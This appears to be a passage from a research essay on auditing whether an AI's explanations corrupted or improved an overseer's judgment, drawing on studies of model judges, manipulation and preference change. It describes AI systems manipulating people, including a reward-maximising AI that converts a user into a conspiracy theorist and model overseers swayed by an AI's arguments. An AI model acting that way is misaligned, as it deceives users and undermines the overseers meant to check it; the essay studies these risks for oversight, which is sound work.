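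Checking for the fourth sign would require many fresh copies to reason at length about the same cases, with the facts but without the AI's text, which none of these studies has done. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) comes closest, with model judges that had given one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence. When asked about the evidence in a fresh context, the same judge often identified material on both sides. In a separate test, the judges usually listed the opposing evidence themselves and then ruled against it in the same exchange. A fresh copy can therefore have all the relevant considerations and still give a bad verdict, so the company should read its reasoning as well as count its answers.

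### Errors that every copy shares

If 900 of 1,000 fresh copies reject the burst-pipe reply, the company knows the model's rejection rate to within about 2 percentage points. But all 1,000 answers come from the same weights, so if the training data gave the model a mistaken idea of what insurers owe their customers, every copy has it. The people in the Texas groups read similar booklets but had different life experiences, whereas the fresh copies' answers differ only by chance.

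Letting the copies confer may make their judgments worse. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven model judges, and none of their voting or discussion methods significantly improved the group's accuracy. In panels without diversity, outnumbered judges switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right. In diverse panels the pattern was reversed. The company should therefore have its copies reason separately and should also add models from other developers, though these will have learned from much of the same public text.

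A copy saved before exposure may also have worse judgment than the exposed model. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures how far evidence moves models from their initial beliefs. After sixteen pieces of evidence, the odds they gave to the true outcome rose by a factor of about 2.7 for Qwen3, the largest increase, and 1.4 for Claude Opus 5, the smallest. An auditor who treated the models' initial answers as correct would have counted this learning as damage.

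Suttle and Lillis reject the before-and-after baseline for legal decisions for a similar reason. A judge is supposed to hear both parties before deciding, so there is no special reason to think her opinion beforehand is right.

An earlier version of a model is also not a reliable stand-in for the later one before its exposure. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave the same machine-learning research proposals to older and newer versions of three judges, none of which had read arguments from an AI in between. The newer Qwen and Gemma were better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, but the newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score. If the company's provider had replaced the model during the year, an auditor could mistake changes like these for the effect of the explanations. Temkit warns that a provider can update the model behind an unchanged name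 without telling anyone, so the company should keep a copy of the weights or at least insist on a fixed version.

Missing knowledge is easier to fix than a shared error. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), researchers gave model judges short explanations of terms they probably didn't know, such as regional expressions or words newer than their training data, and checked whether any changed verdicts were now correct. The insurance company could likewise tell its fresh copies how claims under the second clause work and what customers usually know about it. If the copies then approved the burst-pipe reply, the exposed overseer had probably learned a fact they lacked before the briefing. Someone other than the AI should write the briefing, since a one-sided choice of facts could lead the fresh copies to the same mistake.

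## Whether any sign works without a standard of good judgment

Even with a complete record of its overseer's verdicts and everything she read, the insurance company may be unable to tell whether her judgment got better or worse.

An overseer judges the same 100 replies to customers in January and June, and on 10 of them she changes from rejecting to approving. Each of those 10 replies is true but leaves out something the customer could have used. She was right in January under a strict standard that requires an assistant to volunteer such information, and right in June under a lenient one that requires only true answers. The two standards agree about the other 90 replies, and she judged 80 of those correctly both times.

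| Standard | Correct in January | Correct in June |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 80 |
| Lenient | 80 | 90 |

Her judgment got worse if the strict standard is right, and better if the lenient one is. A test that uses only her verdicts will give the same result in both cases, so whether it shows a decline or an improvement, it will be wrong under one of the standards. Collecting the verdicts more carefully would not help, because nobody disputes what they were.

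Other standards are possible too. Each of the 10 changes could be for the better or for the worse, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answer keys. She improved overall under 386 of them, got worse under 386 and broke even under 252. The company can't tell from the verdicts whether she improved until it has ruled out some of these keys or judged some less likely than others. The likelihood ratios in the earlier examples don't avoid this problem, because they came from groups in which someone had already decided who was corrupted.

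### What each sign rules out

The company can treat drift in an overseer's judgments as a sign of corruption only if it rules out standards under which the AI was right about most of the disputed cases. The AI argued for the lenient standard, so if the company counts the overseer's move towards it as damage, it assumes that the strict standard is correct. Researchers who grade Go professionals with the kind of program that taught them assume instead that the AI's standard is correct.

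Using concentration as a sign of manipulation assumes that the right standard treats the discussed cases like the others. If omissions about water damage and theft are equally wrong, an overseer who accepts only those about water damage must be making a mistake. But they might not be equally wrong, for example if customers who report a theft already get a leaflet that lists everything they can claim. Even if the cases are alike, the pattern doesn't show whether she is wrong to approve the replies about water damage or to reject the ones about theft.

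Checking for lost accuracy rules out standards that conflict with the known answers. But if all the checkable items are among the 90 undisputed replies, the strict and lenient standards fit the known answers equally well. Her score on those replies stayed at 80, but we can't infer anything from that about the other 10 unless her judgment on both kinds of reply rises and falls together.

Failed reproduction rules out standards that differ from what a chosen group concludes after reflection. If fresh reviewers reject all 10 replies, this is evidence against the lenient standard only for someone who trusts the reviewers' reflection more than the AI's argument.

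### AI systems that change the preferences they serve

A similar problem arises for AI systems that try to satisfy people's preferences and can also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for such a system and finds that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that it can hardly do anything.

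They began with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts step by step and a fixed reward function scores each action. In their version, the person has a cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state, and each state has its own reward function. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

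In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back to normal. His ratings depend on his state:

| | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows Bob conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Rating by Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI has three steps and tries to maximise the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step. If it leaves him alone, the total is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, he hates the first step but likes the next two, so the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The AI therefore gets a higher total by converting him, even though he objected at the start.

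In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants more than anything to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. The two examples expose problems with most of the objectives.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The AI converts Bob if it has at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one step |
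| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have become without the AI | The AI can't help him improve on that, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how his preferences develop | Often the AI can only do nothing |
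| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later steps | The AI may offer clickbait, and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose the version, and the AI may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Often the AI can only do nothing |

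Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues proved, for a simple class of models, that an AI with the real-time objective will change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person would give higher ratings on average. But an AI that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

The insurance company faces the same choices when it decides whom to compare its overseer with. If it treats her January verdicts as correct, it uses something like the initial reward and will count anything she learns as damage. If it asks her in June whether her judgment has improved, it uses something like the final reward, and the AI may have shaped her answer.

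Carroll and colleagues also give an example that closely parallels the proof about the 100 replies. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired. Once she has more energy, she wants them, and she thinks the AI should nudge her even when she is tired. Her ratings are numerically identical to Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, and no rule that uses only the ratings can lead to both outcomes.

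Someone could object that the model leaves out the facts that distinguish the two cases, such as that exercise is healthy and the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice. Whoever adds the missing facts also has to decide which facts matter, which again requires choosing a standard.

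### Judging the process

A court can throw out a verdict because someone bribed a juror, without deciding whether the defendant was guilty. An auditor might likewise examine how the AI changed the overseer's mind without deciding which of her judgments were right.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. But it may never act on that incentive, and it may manipulate people without one, for example by imitating manipulative text. It has intent if we can understand it as planning its behaviour to serve some objective, though researchers don't agree on how to measure this.

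Influence is covert to the extent that the person doesn't know how the AI is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues argue that if she knows about the influence, it is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) disagree. They think an AI can manipulate someone who knows what it is doing and how it works.

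Harm is the feature closest to corruption and the hardest to judge neutrally. Researchers have tried to measure it against how people would have changed without the AI. But for a system that recommends news, "without the AI" could mean random articles, a competitor's recommendations or no recommendations at all. People might also have become more polarised without the system. Carroll and colleagues conclude that choosing such a baseline is a value judgment, even if it looks like a technical decision.

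Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. This seems right for an AI that repeats a poor argument until the overseer stops noticing what is wrong with it. But graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may influence people without giving them new information, and they don't seem clearly manipulative. One-sided arguments are also difficult for this definition, because they appeal to reason. The auditor can't call the insurance system's explanations one-sided without knowing which omitted considerations were relevant. Supporters of the lenient standard might say that an assistant isn't responsible for a customer's missed claim, so the explanations didn't need to mention it.

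Supporters of both standards would object if the AI invented evidence or threatened the overseer. To check for faults like these, the auditor needs only an agreed list of bad methods, not an answer key for every reply. That check would show her whether the AI manipulated the overseer, but not whether it made the overseer's judgment worse.

### Training people to recognise manipulation

Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposes a way to build such a list. Developers would train one AI to convince people, by any method that works, of statements that the developers already know to be true or false. A second AI would identify the first AI's manipulative techniques in terms people can understand, and simpler AIs would learn to flag those techniques elsewhere. Davidson distinguishes symmetric techniques, which persuade people of falsehoods almost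 as well as truths, from asymmetric ones, which work much better for truths. People whose advisers used mostly asymmetric techniques would be more likely to reach true conclusions.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether this would work in philosophy. People have no list of philosophical statements they can be very sure about, and they do not clearly understand which arguments are good and which are manipulative. Some forms of deception might also be specific to philosophy, in which case people could not learn to recognise them from other subjects.

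Lukas Finnveden, who shared the general concern, replied that all human ability to reason about philosophy may come from this kind of transfer. Evolution selected people for getting things done in the real world, and the same abilities made them better at philosophy than their ape ancestors. Developers could likewise find habits of thought that work well where people can check the answers, and use those habits where people can't. Dai agreed that this might help, but thought philosophical reasoning may partly involve a different kind of thinking, which the training would miss.

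The training could also lead people to reject good arguments. An imagined case is no evidence about whether a policy covers flooded cellars, so vivid stories would probably be a symmetric technique on factual questions. But philosophers use imagined cases to show what a moral principle implies. A detector trained on factual questions might flag these too, and there would be no answer key to check it against. The approach therefore assumes that arguments that are bad for factual questions are also bad for questions about values.

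### Asking the earlier self

The company could ask the overseer in January what she would be willing to let change her mind, instead of looking for a list that everyone accepts. She might welcome new facts and objections but not flattery or endless repetition. In June, the company would check what the AI did against her answer.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call such attitudes preference-change preferences. The advantage of using them is that the person herself sets the standard, and she can ask to be different. For example, one of the researchers behind the other paper dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and a system that protected all his present tastes would not help him. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender system could ask for consent before showing someone material that would change their preferences,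 much as film ratings warn viewers before they watch.

But people can't always judge a change in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes some experiences, such as having a first child, as transformative. A person can't know what they are like until she has had them, and they may also change what she cares about. Moral learning may sometimes be like this. Suppose the overseer spends a month visiting customers whose homes have flooded. She might have called the visits a waste of time beforehand but later think they taught her more than any argument. Her earlier objection would be poor evidence that the visits corrupted her.

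One reply is that she only has to approve the method, not foresee the result. Medical students agree to years of training without knowing how they will come to see illness. This reply helps if her views about methods are sound and stay her own. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could first change someone's views about acceptable influence and then influence her in ways she now accepts. Her views about methods might also have been bad from the start. Someone raised in a strict sect may refuse to read anything by outsiders, but if she later read a newspaper, few people would say it had corrupted her.

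The company could also ask for her approval afterwards, as Carroll and colleagues suggest in their paper on manipulation. But Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve too. If the company requires approval both before and after, it will reject changes like the one that followed the flood visits. Someone still has to decide when the earlier self is a good judge of methods.

If the overseer is a model, then in June the company can still describe the methods to the saved copy and ask whether it approves of them. But to judge the arguments themselves, the copy would have to read them, and it would then have been exposed too.

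### Choosing an idealised self

The obvious fix is to ask an improved version of the earlier self, with more information and more time to think. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, such an idealised version of her would value it. On this view, a person can be wrong about what is valuable for her, since her present wishes may rest on false beliefs or on motives she would reject if she noticed them.

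But there are many ways to idealise someone, and they may lead to different values. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that bounce off tiny machines. It can't explain their appeal to the ordinary Carlsmith, who would feel safer with a world of happy puppies. On this view, no independent truth about value could settle whether the idealised Carlsmith has understood something precious or gone badly wrong.

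Another of his examples is closer to the insurance overseer's situation. A novel contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic, but it regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who wants to know her idealised values has to decide whether her idealised self would have read it. If she reads it, she will think it showed her a better way to live, but if she doesn't, she may still see it as brainwashing.

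Carlsmith considers whether a process of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked with any content. A speaker who can convince people of anything is a dubious guide. But people also become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The test could also miss some harmful ideas, which may persuade people only because of their particular content.

The person could use her present attitudes to choose which idealised version of herself to trust, but those attitudes may conflict or fail to settle the choice. She could use her idealised attitudes instead, but she would first have to know which idealised version to rely on. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have only the authority people choose to give them. Franklin and colleagues similarly argue that choosing the usual requirements of calm, full information and time to think is itself a preference,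 because some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested idealising a person in small steps, with each version of the person choosing the next. The first few steps are fairly easy to defend, since hardly anyone thinks they reason best when exhausted or under threat. The commenter recognised that the hard questions about which idealisation is best remain after those steps. So the company can let its overseer rest and give her the facts without much controversy. But if it has her read a hundred essays on honesty, whoever selects the essays may determine what she concludes.

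### Comparing two positions directly

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1989) thinks that people who demand an independent standard misunderstand how reasoning works. When he discusses moral disputes with students, someone soon asks for criteria, meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show which side is right. The students say that deep disputes have no such criteria. Taylor replies that even without them, reason can sometimes show that moving from one position to another is a gain, and he describes three ways this can happen.

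1. One position explains the other's failures. Aristotelian physicists believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. Theories of inertia explained both the flight and the physicists' difficulty.
2. One position succeeds in a way that the other can't explain. Earlier science aimed to find people's proper place in a meaningful order, so it didn't treat control over nature as the test of knowledge. But it also implied that such control would always remain limited, and it had no explanation for how much modern science achieved.
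3. The move itself clearly removes an error. For example, someone who realises that she has misread a letter can see that she now understands it better, without appealing to any general theory of letters.

History matters to the second of these arguments. Taylor writes that if the two kinds of science had debated before either had any results, neither could have won. This is encouraging for anyone who studies how verdicts change over time, because what happens after a change may help show whether it was an improvement.

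In June, the overseer can use this kind of argument to say that she corrected an error by learning to tell lying from not volunteering information. But a critic can call the same change a loss, because she stopped noticing how the omission harmed the customer. A third position seems better than both. Reviewers who accept the distinction but still reject the two replies can explain what she got wrong in January and what she overlooked in June. She would find it much harder to explain their view as a mistake.

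But misled people also have stories about how they came to see the truth. Bob might say that he used to believe whatever the authorities told him, and his theory may explain why other people reject it. Taylor answers that the story has to work better in one direction than in the other. Bob's friends can explain his conversion too, perhaps by showing that he trusted invented documents without checking them. If he can explain their doubts only by adding more people to the conspiracy, their account is the better one.

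Someone still has to judge which account is more plausible. To do that, she must recognise when a person has overlooked something or confused two things, and know which oversights matter. This is a standard of good judgment, though a much smaller one than a theory of honesty, and it may not always be enough. Taylor thinks many moral disputes are harder to settle than scientific ones, and suspects that some cultures share too little for arguments from common ground to work between them.

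### Openness to counter-evidence

Some philosophers of education define indoctrination by its result, a person who no longer responds to evidence against a belief he holds. An auditor could test for this without first deciding whether the belief is true, by giving the overseer new evidence against her June verdicts and seeing whether she responds to it.

Suppose the overseer is 80% sure that a reply was acceptable, or odds of 4 to 1. She then learns something that is four times as likely if the reply was unacceptable as if it was acceptable. Her odds should fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. If she stays at 80%, she seems to have stopped responding to evidence.

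However, people who have learned something well also resist bad arguments against it. Anyone who has multiplied 89 by 97 and got 8,633 should ignore an eloquent argument that 8,633 is prime. People can also be corrupted and still be open-minded. In the conspiracy experiments, people whom an AI had misled gave up more belief than they had gained when another AI session corrected them. So openness to correction doesn't show that someone's beliefs are sound, since they may hold a false one that nobody has yet challenged.

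The auditor could improve the test by checking for a double standard. She would describe the same customer survey to two groups of exposed copies of a model overseer, but tell one group that most customers felt deceived and the other that most didn't. If the copies find fault with the survey's methods only when its result goes against the AI's view, they are not judging the methods on their merits. Giving unexposed copies the same test would show how much of this bias was there before exposure.

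Even this test has limits, because it is reasonable to look harder for mistakes in a surprising result. To decide how much harder, the auditor needs to know how surprising the result should have been, which depends on how good the reasons for the belief are. The figure of four in the example raises the same issue. Supporters of the strict standard may consider a customer's anger strong evidence that a reply was wrong, while supporters of the lenient standard may consider it hardly evidence at all. The test therefore assumes some agreement about what counts as evidence and how strong it is.

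### Consistency under reordering and rewording

The least demanding proposal is to check whether the overseer agrees with herself. The company would show her the same reply twice, at different points in a batch or in slightly different words. If she approves it one time and rejects it the other, one of her verdicts is wrong, whichever standard is correct.

This gives the company a limit on her accuracy without an answer key:

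highest possible accuracy = 100% − ½ × share of pairs with conflicting verdicts

If she contradicts herself on 4 of 100 pairs in January and 12 of 100 in June, her highest possible accuracy falls from 98% to 94%. The same reasoning works for separate groups. If an AI argues for approval to half the copies of a model overseer and for rejection to the other half, and every copy gives the verdict the AI argued for, exactly half the copies are wrong about each reply. The company would know that the copies follow the AI regardless of the truth, but not which half it misled.

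But a person can be consistently wrong. An overseer who approves everything never contradicts herself, and the overseer in the example of the 100 replies could have been perfectly consistent in both January and June. Learning can also make people less consistent for a while, just as it can lower their accuracy. So consistency tests can expose some errors, but passing them doesn't show that someone has good judgment.

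The company also has to decide which changes in wording shouldn't matter. "The reply did not mention the other clause" and "the reply concealed the other clause" may describe the same reply, but the second suggests a motive. The company could use only changes that everyone considers irrelevant, such as the order of the replies or the customer's reference number. That list is a standard too, but supporters of the strict and lenient standards could probably agree on it quickly.

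Franklin and colleagues point out that people often resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on how someone presents the issue. They describe the desire for consistency as a kind of preference too. Someone might say that she prefers to follow her feelings in each case, even if they change. But an overseer would find this hard to defend, since customers with identical complaints would get different decisions.

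### How much agreement is enough

All these proposals assume some standard of good judgment, but none requires a full moral theory, which would specify how much honesty matters compared with everything else in every case. To find out whether its overseer's judgment got better or worse, the company only has to work out the right verdict in enough of the cases where hers changed.

Suppose reviewers reread the 10 disputed replies and find that in 7 of them the customer had asked whether he could claim anything else. The AI argued that an assistant owes customers true answers to the questions they ask. On that principle, a reply that ignored the question was not good enough, so even supporters of the lenient standard should agree that the overseer was right to reject those 7 in January. The other 3 remain in dispute. The possible change in her number of correct verdicts is now:

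change = (agreed improvements − agreed mistakes) ± disputed cases

The change in her number of correct verdicts is (0 − 7) ± 3, so she lost between 4 and 10. She got worse under every standard still being considered, even though nobody has settled what an assistant must volunteer. If the reviewers had agreed on only 4 of the replies, the range would have run from a loss of 10 to a gain of 2, and the company couldn't have told whether she got better or worse. The company can tell the direction of the change when the difference between agreed improvements and agreed mistakes is larger than the number of disputed cases.

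This calculation counts all mistakes equally, which the rivals may not accept. A reply that made a customer lose his house would matter more than one that wasted an hour of his time. The rivals would then also need to agree roughly on how serious each mistake was.

We have reason to expect some common ground. Taylor observes that even people who try to justify the crimes of the Nazis don't openly reject the rule against murder. They claim that the victims weren't really human or had done something terrible, and those claims can be rationally criticized. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a person's changing preferences should count.

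Sometimes people with different standards will agree on too few cases. Those who disagree about whether judges should weigh costs and benefits at all, for example, may agree on almost none of the rulings that changed after the economics courses. The company could then weight the results by its confidence in each standard. If it is 70% sure of the strict standard and 30% sure of the lenient one, the expected change across the original 10 replies is 10 × (30% − 70%), a loss of 4 correct verdicts. But those percentages come from the company's own moral judgment, so it would be more open to report both results and say which standard produces each.

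Rivals can also agree on something false, especially if they have all read the same AI's explanations. The company could guard against this by having them write down their common standard in January, before any of them reads the explanations. But by June they may have good reasons to revise it, and keeping it fixed would prevent them from using what they have learned. If they revise it, someone has to judge whether the new standard is better.
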